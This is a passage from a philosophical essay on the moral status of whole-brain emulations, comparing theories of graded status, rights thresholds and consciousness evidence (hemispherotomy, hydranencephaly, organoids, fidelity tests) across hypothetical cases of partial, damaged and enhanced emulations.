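The animal-rights philosopher Tom Regan thought that every "subject-of-a-life", a being with capacities such as beliefs, desires, perception, memory and a sense of the future, has equal inherent value. He held that nobody may use such a being merely as a means to benefit others. He didn't draw an exact line, but he counted mentally normal mammals aged one year or more as subjects-of-a-life. A faithful copy of a grown mouse would probably qualify, so on Regan's view the laboratory may not run the test on Case E at all. Case B is less certain to qualify, because its memory is broken.

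Most people reject unitarianism, but DeGrazia and Millum give reasons not to put too much weight on this. People benefit greatly from believing that animals matter less, and they have long been biased against those they see as very different from themselves. Animals can't vote or argue publicly for their own interests. An emulation would be in a similar position, and a company renting out copies of Case E would be among those judging how much Case E matters, despite its financial interest in the answer.

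Kagan thinks unitarianism has consequences that are too hard to accept, including one about equality. Many people believe that the worse off have a stronger claim to help. A mouse's life contains much less good than a human's, so if mice had the same status as people, they would seem to have a stronger claim than people to almost any help. Kagan finds this absurd. A unitarian can avoid the conclusion by denying that the worse off have a stronger claim, and some unitarians never accepted that they do. In a review essay on Kagan's book, van der Deijl rejects two of the central premises in Kagan's case for hierarchy.

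### Two levels

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), considered a view he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". *'Utilitarianism for animals: deontology for people' and the doing/allowing distinction* quotes his formula, which is to maximise the total happiness of all living beings but put strict limits on what anyone may do to human beings. On this view, a mouse's pain can count in full, but only people are protected from being sacrificed to improve the total. A welfare code for animals combined with a rights regime for humans closely resembles this view. Nozick himself doubted that utilitarianism was sufficient even for animals.

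The label and the formula also give different results for Cases B and F. Case B comes from a human being but may not be a person in the philosophical sense, while Case F may be a person but is not human. Anyone who adopts a two-level view has to decide whether the upper level is for humans or for persons.

The paper that quotes Nozick objects to the maximising half. If being a person is important enough to limit what others may do to someone, it should also affect what that person must do for others. People should then be free to pursue their own lives even when they could create more happiness by helping animals. Without that freedom, someone with a spare server could have a duty to fill it with contented copies of Case E.

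*Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (2022) qualifies the frequent claim that two-level views match common sense. Many studies have asked people whether they would kill an innocent human to save several others, and a majority often says it would be wrong. But many people accept exceptions if the consequences of refusing are severe enough, so they are not strict Kantians even about humans. They seem to treat rights as strong protections that can be overridden.

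McMahan bases moral status on mental capacities instead of species. He distinguishes a morality of respect, which applies to persons, from a morality of interests, which applies to all sentient beings. In 2002 he suggested an intermediate status for human infants and cognitively advanced animals such as the higher primates. By 2008 he was considering degrees of status that rise with psychological capacity up to full status. Case F would probably have an intermediate status, if it is not a person.

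In *Once More Without Feeling*, Mogensen argues that some possible beings fall under the morality of respect alone. These beings are autonomous, and others should respect their choices, but nothing can go well or badly for them. If he is right, a being can be owed respect without being owed concern for its suffering. An emulation of this kind would have a stronger claim than a mouse to refuse an experiment but a weaker claim to pain relief, so no single scale of moral status could rank the two correctly.

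### Rights that weaken by degrees

In a 2008 paper, DeGrazia described with approval, but did not clearly endorse, a view on which moral status rises with the extent of a being's interests and levels off at personhood. In later work, he and Millum instead give equal weight to the equal interests of all sentient beings and place the differences in rights. Persons have rights because they have a narrative identity, meaning they understand themselves as having a life story. Beings with some awareness of themselves over time, but no full life story, have rights that are easier to override. Sentient beings with no self-awareness have no rights, although DeGrazia and Millum extend rights on other grounds to certain humans who are not persons.

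It may seem strange that a right could be weaker without disappearing. The usual explanation is a threshold. Suppose *h* is the harm someone wants to inflict and *b* is the benefit to others. A right of strength *T* forbids the harm unless

*b* > *T* · *h*

A utilitarian sets *T* at 1 for everybody, and an absolute right makes *T* infinite. Suppose *T* is 500 for Case B and 3 for Case E, and the laboratory's painful test, with *h* = 10, would prevent 1,000 units of pain in later emulations. That benefit exceeds the 30 units required for Case E but not the 5,000 required for Case B, so the laboratory may run the test only on the mouse.

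These thresholds apply only when someone wants to harm a being for the benefit of others. If a software fault is causing equal pain in both emulations and an engineer has to choose which to fix first, the thresholds give neither a stronger claim. Status weights of 0.5 for Case B and 0.1 for the mouse would put Case B first. A system that uses thresholds can therefore give Case B much stronger protection from experimenters without treating the mouse's pain as less bad.

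In his lectures *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2016), Kagan defends the view that animals differ from people, and from one another, in the significance of their lives, in how much their goods and bads matter, and in the rights they have. He argues that the features underlying moral standing come in degrees, and that a being with more of them should count for more unless there is some special explanation to the contrary. On this view, animals count, but for less than people, and some animals count for less than others. He does not mean this as a defence of how people treat animals now, which he calls a moral horror.

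### Why only a few steps?

Kagan thinks the right moral rules would recognize only a few levels of status, although his argument, taken literally, suggests a smooth scale with a slightly different status for every being. His reason is a view he calls practical realism, which holds that moral rules should suit the limited knowledge and motivation of the people who have to follow them. With twenty levels, people would struggle to tell which one an animal belongs to and would make many mistakes. He guesses that the best system would have about half a dozen levels at most.

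Kagan illustrates degrees of moral status with a ranking of animals, though he says he knows too little about them to insist on it. Below persons he puts the most intelligent animals, such as great apes, dolphins and squid, followed by dogs, pigs and parrots. Rabbits, cows and squirrels come next, then fish, reptiles and most birds, with insects and spiders at the bottom. People would normally place an animal by its species, because nobody can investigate each animal's mind before dealing with it, but they would make exceptions for obvious cases. If a miraculous vitamin enabled a golden retriever to discuss its plans for next summer, the dog should have the status of a person.

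Case F is close to this example. It is labeled "pig", which would put it with dogs and parrots, but its language and planning are good evidence that the label is misleading. Case E can keep the level of a mouse. Case B has no species to go by, and Kagan leaves several possibilities open for severely impaired humans. They might have a lower status than other people but a higher one than animals with similar minds, partly because they could have been persons. If people can't follow rules that treat impaired humans like animals, or are bad at telling who falls just short of being a person, the best rules might give nearly all impaired humans full status. It is unclear whether people would find it similarly hard to treat Case B like a mouse, since a damaged program without a face may not arouse the feelings that protect a hospital patient.

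An engineer can record the activity of every model neuron in an emulation, but nobody knows how to turn such a record into a measure of moral status, so it doesn't yet support a finer scale for emulations than for animals. People would also have the usual reasons to underestimate an emulation's status. Kagan thinks most people, left to judge individual animals for themselves, would place them far too low, and he sees this as a reason to rely on broad categories.

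The number of levels depends on how well people can sort beings in practice, and Kagan admits that he is guessing. If people sorted badly enough, practical realism would lead to a single level for everyone (unitarianism), or to one level for persons and another for animals. Kagan considers both too pessimistic about human judgement.

### Ranking human beings

If more developed capacities give mice a higher status than flies, they should also give some people a higher status than others. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. Clarke and Savulescu note that Aristotle used such an idea to defend slavery, claiming that some people lacked the capacity for significant deliberation and foresight and so needed masters. Philosophers still include planning for the future among the capacities they propose as the basis of full moral status.

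Kagan first replies that the differences among ordinary adults are trivial next to the difference between a person and a fly, so people can ignore them in practice. Practical realism goes further and puts all ordinary adults on the same level, because a system with only a few levels has too few to distinguish among them. But then human equality depends on how hard the differences are to measure, which is not very reassuring for emulations. Suppose a company runs sound copies of two healthy adults and can show that one plans further ahead and makes fewer errors. If equality were only a rule for people who can't measure such differences, the company would have a reason to give the two unequal protection.

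John Rawls offered a stronger reply in *A Theory of Justice*. Some points inside a circle are closer to the centre than others, but all are equally inside it. Rawls called being inside the circle a range property, and he thought the capacity for moral personality, meaning a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good, could work the same way. Anyone with the required minimum of this capacity is owed equal justice, and having more makes no difference.

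This describes how equality could work but doesn't explain why people should ignore the differences inside the circle. Ian Carter argues in *Respect and the Basis of Equality* (2011) that they should because respecting someone as an agent partly means refusing to examine and grade the abilities that make them one. As long as someone meets the minimum, others should treat them as opaque. For example, a government that tested voters' reasoning and weighted their votes accordingly would insult them even if the tests were accurate.

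The law could treat an emulation as opaque even though its makers can inspect every connection. It would let the company inspect its two adults for repairs but bar it from using the results to set their protection, much as a surgeon looks inside patients without ranking their rights by what the scan reveals. This approach helps only emulations that meet the minimum, and someone has to inspect Case B, or at least test it, to find out whether it does.

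The philosopher Richard Arneson objects that any such minimum is arbitrary. Suppose a capacity runs from 0 to 100 and the line is at 50. A being at 51 then has the same status as one at 95, but a fundamentally different status from one at 49. If the capacity is important enough for two points to make such a difference at the line, it is hard to see why 44 points make no difference above it. Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, similarly objects that McMahan and Regan both base a momentous difference in status on an insignificant factual difference. Ebert thinks McMahan's intermediate status does not solve the problem.

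Nearly everyone in this debate faces this difficulty. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* (2025) observes that most of the properties philosophers cite, including sentience, come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both why a property matters and how much of it is enough. It treats such thresholds as arbitrary but indispensable, and it doubts that anyone can reconcile the equality of persons with their superiority over animals. Unitarians who reject the line at personhood usually draw another at having interests. *Misadventures of Sentience* (2019) argues against the unitarian political theorist Alasdair Cochrane that interests also vary in complexity and strength. If he can treat having interests as all-or-nothing, defenders of personhood can treat personhood the same way.

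A line can be useful even when its exact position is arbitrary, as with a voting age, which is better than testing each voter. Arbitrariness is a more serious objection when the line determines protection from painful experiments, because a being just below it could lose almost everything. Adding steps, each with a slightly weaker right, reduces how much a being loses by falling just below any one line. Ebert's complaint still applies, because there are then more lines to defend.

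### Does any property raise moral status?

All these versions of hierarchy assume that some property can raise the moral status of a being that already has moral status. The bioethicist David Wendler denies this in his book *Life without degrees of moral status* (2023). His related paper, *Degrees of Moral Status*, describes "two-factor accounts", in which one property, such as sentience, gives a being moral status and another, such as rationality, is supposed to increase it. Critics have mostly attacked what these accounts imply for humans who lack the second property, a debate that Wendler thinks has reached an impasse. He instead questions whether the second property increases moral status at all, raising two challenges that he calls the problem of relevance and the need for a threshold.

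Pain illustrates the problem of relevance. Suppose Case F and an ordinary pig emulation both have a simulated toothache of the same intensity. Case F can talk and plan, but it is hard to see why this should make its toothache matter more. If it also worries about what the toothache means, the worry is a further harm and counts separately. Once all such effects are counted, a higher moral status seems to give no additional reason to put more weight on Case F's pain.

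The need for a threshold brings back Arneson's objection. If rationality raises moral status and some people are more rational than others, a defender of human equality has to say that above some level, more rationality no longer raises status. But a property that raises moral status would presumably keep raising it as the property increased.

The toothache example is a strong argument against unequal weights but a weaker one against different kinds of protection, because a capacity can be relevant to one protection without making a being matter more in general. Case F can understand a proposed experiment and refuse it, so a rule requiring its consent protects that ability. The same rule would do nothing for a mouse. Mikeda avoids Wendler's challenge by tying each obligation to the capacity it protects. Wendler could accept the consent rule and deny that it involves a higher status, since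 Case F simply has an interest that the mouse lacks, but the laboratory's obligations would be the same either way.

The protection against being sacrificed for others is harder to explain. Case F can refuse, which gives the laboratory a reason to ask it first. But Case E also has an interest in not suffering for others' benefit, and it isn't obvious why a right against such suffering should require language or foresight. DeGrazia and Millum base the rights of persons on the longer-term interests that come with having a life story. These interests help explain a right not to be killed or imprisoned, since both would cut the story short. They give less support to a special right against an hour of pain, which may do little damage to a life story and which a mouse minds just as much while it lasts.

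### Beings above humans

A scale of moral status need not put human beings at the top. An engineer who enlarged the emulated pig's frontal cortex until it could plan like a child (Case F) might continue until it planned better than any adult. If the ability to plan raises moral status, this emulation would have a higher status than the people who made it. Kagan accepts that beings with a higher status than ours are possible, and finds the thought humbling but not unacceptable.

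Clarke and Savulescu are more worried. They imagine a runaway trolley that will kill one human unless someone diverts it towards five sheep. Most people would divert it. If humans' higher status justifies this, then beings with a higher status than humans could use the same reasoning to justify sacrificing five humans to save one of their own. They might instead regard human status as having an absolute value that the arrival of superior beings does not reduce, but they would then be treating humans better than most humans treat sheep.

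The philosopher Nicholas Agar concludes that people have no duty to create beings of higher moral status and have good reason not to. Ingmar Persson accuses him of bias towards ordinary humans. Persson argues that if morality allows these beings to put themselves first, humans have no moral complaint when they do. Agar replies that justice gives priority to the worst off, who would be the humans in such a world.

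Philosophers also disagree about whether such a status is possible. According to Clarke and Savulescu, Allen Buchanan allows that it is, but thinks that any argument that particular beings have it would be unconvincing, because people cannot conceive of such beings. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) attributes to him the stronger claim that enhancement could not raise moral status at all. It also cites J. Gray's argument that radical enhancement might lower it.

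Gray's suggestion affects one of Clarke and Savulescu's arguments. They consider a case in which a human and a more intelligent post-human are both about to die, only one can be saved, and nobody knows whether the post-human has a higher status or an equal one. They conclude that one should save the post-human, because doing so cannot be wrong in either case, while saving the human might be. This assumes that the post-human's status is not lower. If enhancement might also lower a being's status, either choice could be wrong. Clarke and Savulescu also allow that people may sometimes favour members of their own group.

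Giving everyone the same status would not solve the problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, distinguish a super-patient, which has a higher moral status than humans, from a super-beneficiary, which gets much more well-being from the same resources. A super-beneficiary can have the same status as a human. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year. If each month of life is equally good, the energy does 120 times as much good when it goes to the digital minds. Such minds might also run thousands of times faster than a brain, or feel much more pleasure and less pain. A strict utilitarian would then have to give them all resources.

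Numbers can have the same effect for very simple beings. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, combine the principle that moral concern should be proportional to a being's capacity for pleasure and pain with the assumption that an insect has at least a millionth of the human capacity. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. Multiplying gives

10¹⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹³

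or as much capacity as ten trillion humans, more than a thousand times the actual human population. One of the two authors is tempted to accept that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, and the other would sooner change the principle. Unlike insects, copies of Case E would multiply as fast as someone could buy processors, so the owner of a large enough data centre could create a population whose interests outweighed those of a city.

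Rights with thresholds offer humans some protection. If humans have a right that forbids harming them unless the benefit is 10,000 times greater, a being with higher status may have an even stronger right, but the human threshold stays at 10,000. If interests are instead given unequal weights, a large enough weight on the other side can justify any sacrifice. But rights against harm do little to settle who should get scarce electricity or public money. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise for a very rich future in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. They think both sides could regard this as nearly as good as having everything, although they admit it would be hard to stop the stronger side from breaking the agreement later.

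### The price of steps

The most defensible version considered here counts equal pains equally, takes account of real differences in interests, and divides the kinds of protection into a few levels. The lower levels can include rights that are easier to override. This version avoids Wendler's toothache problem because it never discounts a pain because a less capable being feels it. It also doesn't rank ordinary people against one another, provided that they are all at the same level and something like Carter's refusal to assess their individual capacities keeps them there.

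A system of steps has drawbacks. Each step needs a threshold that someone could call arbitrary, and the protection that persons have and mice lack still needs a better justification than anyone has given. The system also offers Case B less than many people would want. If Case B has no more self-awareness than Case E, a system based on present capacities puts them on the same step. The laboratory is not permitted to give the mouse's pain a tenth of the weight it gives Case B's, so anyone who wants to spare Case B at the mouse's expense has to show that Case B would be harmed more, or that it has a right based on something other than its present capacities.

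## Is there anyone to protect in a partial emulation?

Every step on such a scale presupposes a being that can feel something, and Case A, the emulated patch of human visual cortex, may feel nothing. The best evidence comes from living brains that surgery, disease or experiments have reduced to parts. This evidence can suggest which parts of a brain are necessary for experience, but it can't show whether a computer copy of those parts would experience anything, because every example consists of living neurons.

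### Awareness without a body

Case A cannot move or report anything, but that doesn't rule out experience. *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (Bayne, Seth and Massimini, 2020) defines an "island of awareness" as a stream of consciousness that sensory input does not shape and movement cannot express. Some drugs and illnesses come close to producing one. The anaesthetic ketamine can block sensation enough for surgery and still leave patients with vivid, sometimes terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, can paralyse people so deeply that they seem brain-dead, and some who recovered remembered being vividly conscious. But these people had whole brains and could describe their experiences later.

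Bayne and his co-authors discuss three candidates for a true island: a brain outside its skull, a surgically isolated hemisphere, and brain tissue grown from stem cells. In 2019 Vrselja and colleagues studied the first kind by connecting pigs' brains, up to four hours after death, to a machine that supplied oxygen and nutrients. The machine maintained circulation and many cell functions for several hours, and some synapses became active, but the team saw no brain-wide activity. The fluid pumped through the brains contained a substance that inhibits neurons, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done without it.

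The nearest biological counterpart to Case A is the cortical slab, which is smaller than any of these. Experimenters make one by cutting beneath a piece of an animal's cortex to separate it from the rest of the brain. A slab of 10 by 6 millimetres is mostly silent, with a burst of activity every 10 to 30 seconds. One of 30 by 20 millimetres, about the size of a single fold of cortex, settles into a slow rhythm of roughly one cycle per second, like that of dreamless sleep. So a small, isolated piece of cortex behaves differently from the same piece in a waking brain. Case A is less isolated than a slab, because it receives signals like those from the eyes. But a waking visual cortex also receives input from the brainstem and thalamus that keeps its neurons excitable, and Case A has this only if its makers supply it.

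### Cortex disconnected in living patients

Surgeons treat some children with severe epilepsy by cutting all the connections between the diseased cortex, often an entire hemisphere, and the rest of the brain, leaving the tissue in place with its blood supply. After this operation, called a hemispherotomy, the child is conscious and can say so, but nobody can find out whether the isolated tissue is conscious by asking it.

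Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, compared brain-wave recordings from ten children before and after surgery. The children were between 2 and 11 years old at the first recording. Seven had a whole hemisphere disconnected and three a large region at the back and side. They lay awake with 19 electrodes on their scalps, and the second recording took place 20 months after surgery on average. The researchers discarded every stretch with epileptic discharges and measured how the power *P* of the remaining signal falls as its frequency *f* rises:

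log *P*(*f*) ≈ *a* + *b* · log *f*

The slope *b*, called the spectral exponent, is always negative here and becomes more negative when slow waves dominate. Other studies have found that it tracks consciousness across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. After surgery, the exponent fell in the isolated cortex of all ten children and did not change significantly on the connected side. The team compared these values with those of 44 children without neurological problems who had fallen asleep during a recording. Values in the connected cortex matched those recorded during wakefulness. Values in the isolated cortex were between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, and still were in recordings up to three years after the operation.

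The resemblance to sleep is incomplete. The isolated cortex produced no sleep spindles, which are short bursts of activity that depend on the thalamus, and its slow waves were smaller and longer than those in normal sleep. Activity in the diseased cortex had also been somewhat slow before surgery. Scalp electrodes can also miss a small region of wake-like activity surrounded by slow waves.

Slow waves don't prove unconsciousness either. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have them while conscious. In a survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of reports from the deepest stage of sleep described no experience, but a sizeable minority described some. Massimini, the senior author, said in Scientific American's *Can a severed brain remain conscious?* that slow waves are a useful sign of unconsciousness but "not watertight". His co-author Anil Seth thinks the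 most sensible reading is that the isolated hemisphere has no consciousness or less than usual.

Electrical recordings are a better guide here than brain scans, which at first seem to point the other way. The recordings distinguish waking from deep sleep, and these scans often cannot. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) scanned 26 people after hemispherotomies to look for the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active together when people daydream or remember. Only eight of the isolated hemispheres had little enough damage in those regions to analyse. In these eight, activity in the network's regions still rose and fell together much as in healthy people, although the usual opposition between this network and other areas was weaker. Bauer and colleagues consider the network necessary for consciousness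 but not sufficient. Finding one is weak evidence of consciousness, because such networks also persist in coma and under general anaesthesia.

An isolated hemisphere is far larger than the patch of visual cortex in Case A, and for years before surgery it belonged to a child who could see and hear. If even that hemisphere enters a state like deep sleep, the patch alone is unlikely to experience anything.

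### Children born with almost no cortex

Children with hydranencephaly are the best reason to doubt what the evidence so far might suggest, that experience depends on the cortex and the rest of the brain only keeps the cortex awake. These children lose most of the cortex before birth, usually keep the brainstem, and can live for decades. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that brainstem mechanisms are an integral part of consciousness, citing these children and the purposeful behaviour of mammals whose cortex had been removed in experiments.

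*Consciousness without cortex* (Aleman and Merker, 2014) reports a survey of 108 people caring for such children. Aleman ran a support group for the families and recruited the participants through it and a related website. Around 90 people answered a typical question.

| Question about the child | Yes |
|---|---|
| Feels pain | 96% |
| Knows close family members | 91% |
| Smiles | 89% |
| Shows fear or dislike | 67% |
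| Understands what people say | 38% |
| Makes choices | 27% |
| Has touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt | 9% |

Of 98 carers asked about their child's usual mood, 58 chose "happy" and 13 "irritable". Many gave specific examples, such as a child who smiled at familiar voices but not at strangers'. Science News' *Consciousness in the Raw* reported that some of the children Merker had described earlier learned to work a toy with a switch. However, only 31 per cent of carers in the survey said their child used switches on purpose.

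The survey has obvious weaknesses. The participants were volunteers from about 200 families in touch with the group, and they loved the children whose behaviour they were interpreting. Nobody checked their answers by observing the children. Most of those who described how the child showed pain mentioned crying, which may be a reflex. The low figure for rubbing a sore spot is weak evidence, since most of these children have severe difficulty moving. Even if every answer is accurate, a sceptic can doubt the conclusion. *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*, a post on a philosophy blog, agrees that the children wake, sleep, respond and show preferences, but asks whether any of it feels like something to them. It suggests looking for a difference like the one between REM and other sleep, which would be some evidence that they have experiences.

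Still, the survey makes it hard to treat the absence of a cortex as proof that nobody is there. But it has a further limit for emulations. Merker's co-authored paper notes that the brainstem may sustain consciousness particularly where it has matured without ever receiving signals from a cortex. An emulation of an adult's brainstem would copy one that had worked with a cortex for decades, and it might do much less on its own.

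### Brain tissue grown in a laboratory

Cerebral organoids are small three-dimensional structures, grown from human stem cells, that organise themselves somewhat like a developing brain. Some contain mature neurons and produce electrical waves that share features with a premature baby's. The organoids that Bayne and colleagues described in 2020 had no blood vessels and no proper overall anatomy. They also had no history of contact with the world, which is necessary for consciousness according to some theories. Case A has something like that history, because its wiring developed in a person who could see.

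Bayne and his co-authors recommend the perturbational complexity index for tissue that cannot produce behaviour. To calculate it, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record how the activity spreads and measure how complex the response is. The index can detect consciousness in people who are dreaming or on ketamine, whose behaviour gives no sign of it.

Cecconi, Laureys and Annen, in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, object that scores from people may mean nothing in other systems. A body temperature of 40°C indicates illness in a woman at rest but is healthy for many birds. Slices of occipital cortex, which contains the visual cortex, score about 0.2 on a version of the index. That score would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but nobody can calibrate the scale for slices because slices can't report experiences. Bayne, Seth and Massimini agreed that scores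 from slices and people are not yet directly comparable, but replied that anyone who attributes consciousness to animals also has to extend markers beyond the humans they were tested on.

Both sides' points apply to Case A. Its makers could run the test perfectly, because they have access to every model neuron, but they would still not know which scores should worry them. A low score would be mildly reassuring and a high one would be a reason for caution, though Cecconi and colleagues point out that unconscious networks may also be complex.

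Organoid researchers already join organoids of different kinds into "assembloids", for example by combining brain tissue with retinal tissue that responds to light. McKeown (2023), in *Cerebral Organoid Research Ethics and Pinning the Tail on the Donkey*, expects this work to eventually produce something that can suffer, because better models of brain disorders have to resemble brains more closely. Researchers could look for the point at which suffering begins only by creating beings that suffer. McKeown thinks they should continue and accept the risk for the sake of human patients, though he concedes that critics can call this preference for humans speciesist. His argument is weaker for emulations, because some organoid research may need to induce stress in living tissue, whereas a modeller can often disconnect a pain circuit, run a test for half a second, or inspect a new model before starting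 it.

### What the theories imply for Case A

On most scientific theories of consciousness, Case A is unlikely to be conscious. The global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when activity ignites across a wide network that includes frontal and parietal regions or their functional equivalents. Higher-order theories require a system that represents the brain's own states. Case A has neither. Externalist theories, on which consciousness extends into the body and surroundings, also exclude it. Victor Lamme's theory is more favourable, because it holds that feedback among visual areas can be enough for visual experience. But even if Case A had some experience of edges or colours, nothing in the patch seems able to make that experience pleasant or unpleasant, so it would be conscious but not sentient.

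Integrated information theory allows consciousness in small amounts, depending on how strongly a system's parts affect one another as a whole. A living patch of cortex might therefore have a little. But the theory applies to the physical hardware, and its leading supporters deny that running any program, even a brain simulation, makes an ordinary digital computer conscious. John Searle reached a similar conclusion on different grounds, pointing out that simulating a storm leaves nobody wet. If they are right, Case A has no experience, but neither does a perfect emulation of a healthy adult, so these views give no reason to treat partial emulations worse than whole ones. The work on islands of awareness can't refute these views, because all its cases have neurons. In their reply to Cecconi and colleagues, Bayne, Seth and Massimini set aside the question of what a mind is made of for this reason.

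The theories disagree more usefully about which larger models might be conscious:

| What the emulation contains | Global workspace theory | Merker's brainstem view | No digital computer is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch of visual cortex (Case A) | No | No | No |
| Whole cortex, with artificial input to keep it active | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| Upper brainstem with sensory input, no cortex | No | Possibly | No |
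| Cortex, thalamus and brainstem together | Possibly | Possibly | No |

A brainstem has far fewer neurons than a cortex, but on Merker's view an emulation of the brainstem could matter morally even if a much larger emulation of the cortex did not. A rule based on neuron counts could therefore protect the wrong emulation.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Connecting a partial emulation to a body and watching what it does may not settle these disputes, because behaviour does not always reflect inner workings. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) explain this for agency, the capacity to act, in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*. (This is Brett Kagan of the company Cortical Labs, not the philosopher Shelly Kagan.) A brain can keep its capacities when its body prevents it from using them, and two systems that act alike can work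 very differently inside. The paper also mentions people with blindsight, who have damage to the visual cortex and respond to things they report not seeing. The same problems arise when judging sentience from behaviour.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill 2026) showed how badly an emulation's behaviour can mislead. A University of Washington team connected the connectome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm with no legs, to a simulated fruit fly body. Sensory signals from the fly's body went into the worm's network. The team placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs, and trained it by deep reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a network to earn a higher score, in this case for imitating the walking of real flies. The training changed only this added network, not the worm's wiring.

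The result walked very realistically. The team calls it "biologically meaningless" because it doesn't show how worms or flies move. Reviewers for the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis and a fuller description of the methods. The experiment shows that good walking is not evidence of a faithful brain when a trained component sits between the brain and the legs, though it doesn't show that every virtual fly is a fake.

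The same trick could produce false signs of suffering. An engineer could connect Case A to a virtual face and train the connection to make the face wince whenever the patch received certain signals. The face would look distressed to visitors, but only because of the training. The reverse mistake is more worrying. If engineers trained a connection to produce only calm, steady movement, a larger emulation could be in pain while its body showed no sign of it. Behaviour is better evidence in children with hydranencephaly, because their smiles and cries come from their own nervous systems rather than from a component trained to imitate them.

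### Tests of fidelity

If watching an emulation isn't enough, developers need a more systematic check. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose a battery of tests covering the model's neural activity and the emulated individual's performance on a wide range of skills. They define fidelity by how well the model's behaviour matches that of the original person, or of typical brains. They also want legal and ethical standards to recommend a minimum set of tests.

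Linssen and Koene propose the tests because modellers constantly have to trade accuracy against computation. Halving a simulation's time step usually makes it more accurate but doubles the computation. Dividing each neuron into more compartments captures its electrical behaviour better but also takes more computation. Even rare scanning errors can add up, and an emulation missing enough synapses might wake with amnesia. Nobody knows in advance which shortcuts do harm, so Linssen and Koene would let developers look for the highest fidelity their budget allows, using the tests to measure it.

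Passing would show that a whole emulation had kept many of the person's abilities, and perhaps their memories, which would matter to anyone paying to have their brain copied. It wouldn't show that the emulation feels anything. Linssen and Koene assume for the sake of argument that emulation is feasible and set aside debates about consciousness, so a pass can't be evidence for what they have assumed.

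The tests could also reward the wrong thing. Suppose two versions of an emulation perform equally well, but the cheaper one leaves out a process that normally ends pain once an injury heals. The tests would give the developer no reason to pay for the version whose pain ends. A system like the digital sphinx could also pass any test of walking. Linssen and Koene guard against this in principle by requiring an emulation to copy the brain's mechanisms. A practical safeguard would be to rerun each test with scrambled wiring or another species' connectome. If the score hardly changes, it doesn't depend much on the copied wiring.

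A partial emulation such as Case A has no skills to examine, so its makers could only check whether its neurons respond to images as the original patch did. Even if every response matched, the copy might experience nothing, because the original patch may have contributed to sight only as part of a whole brain. For the same reason, it is unclear how a rule that gives an emulation the mental properties of its original would apply to a part. Failing a test doesn't make a model safe to mistreat either, since a poor copy of the brainstem might get the person's reflexes wrong and still be capable of distress.

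### Adding regions one at a time

Suppose Case A's makers extend it step by step, adding the rest of the visual cortex, then the other areas of the cortex, then the thalamus, and finally the brainstem and the circuits involved in pain and emotion. If any emulation can be sentient, one of these additions could probably turn a model without experience into one that suffers. In most of the theories, consciousness depends on how particular parts work together, so a model could lack it until the last of those parts was in place. McKeown warns that experience may come by degrees instead of at a threshold, but that would only make the change less abrupt.

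A partial emulation might become conscious without the addition of another brain region. Bayne and colleagues distinguish two roles that the structures beneath the cortex could have. They might only cause the cortex to become active in the right way, or their activity might be part of what consciousness consists of. If they are only a cause, something else could replace them, and a silent model of the whole cortex might become conscious when an engineer raised the excitability of its neurons. Doing this in a patient would require stimulating an epileptic hemisphere, but in an emulation the engineer might only have to change one number in a settings file, perhaps just to get rid of the slow waves. If the lower structures are part of consciousness itself, no setting would be enough, and adding those structures would be the step that needs scrutiny.

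Protection should therefore start before the first run of any model that combines most of the cortex with a thalamus and brainstem, or with artificial input that replaces theirs. It should also cover an upper brainstem that receives sensory signals, even without a cortex, because Merker may be right and such a model would be easy to overlook. A welfare code would require little beyond silencing any pain circuits that the research didn't need. The makers would keep early runs short and stop them if activity changed from a sleep-like pattern to a complex, waking one. Case A on its own would not qualify, even with more visual cortex, because more detailed sight would not make it able to mind what it sees.

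When a laboratory removes regions from a whole emulation, it should make the opposite presumption, that what remains can still suffer. For example, it might switch off the cortex during a painful experiment and regard this as an anaesthetic. But if the brainstem can sustain suffering by itself, the emulation would still be in pain and unable to complain. Until someone has ruled that out, the laboratory should silence the pain circuits as well.

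## What is owed to a damaged human emulation?

Case B, the damaged copy of an adult, is visibly distressed. If its makers presume that it can suffer, they owe it relief from pain, as they would a mouse. Whether they must also keep it running, and for how long, depends partly on what went wrong and whether anyone can repair the damage.

### Where the damage comes from

If decay or lost sections leave gaps in a scan, every emulation made from it will have the same gaps. Wrong guesses about synapse strengths can also do harm, perhaps by leaving an emulation forgetful or constantly frightened. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) says the primary challenge today is turning wiring data into a working emulation. So even a well-preserved and well-scanned brain could produce something like Case B.

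People may also damage working emulations by experimenting on them. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes how a company in a competitive market could experiment on emulated workers. It could alter copies of a good worker to mimic the effects of drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, test them and build the next generation from the best. Shulman expects most such alterations to leave the copies cognitively impaired or mentally ill, and thinks the experiments would be feasible only if the company could delete the failures and reuse their computing power. He is predicting the effects of commercial pressure, not recommending the practice, but his prediction means that better technology might increase the number of damaged emulations.

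The cause of the damage determines what a repair has to work with:

| Cause of the damage | What a repair has to work with |
|---|---|
| Decay before preservation, or lost sections | Nothing from the donor, so engineers have to guess |
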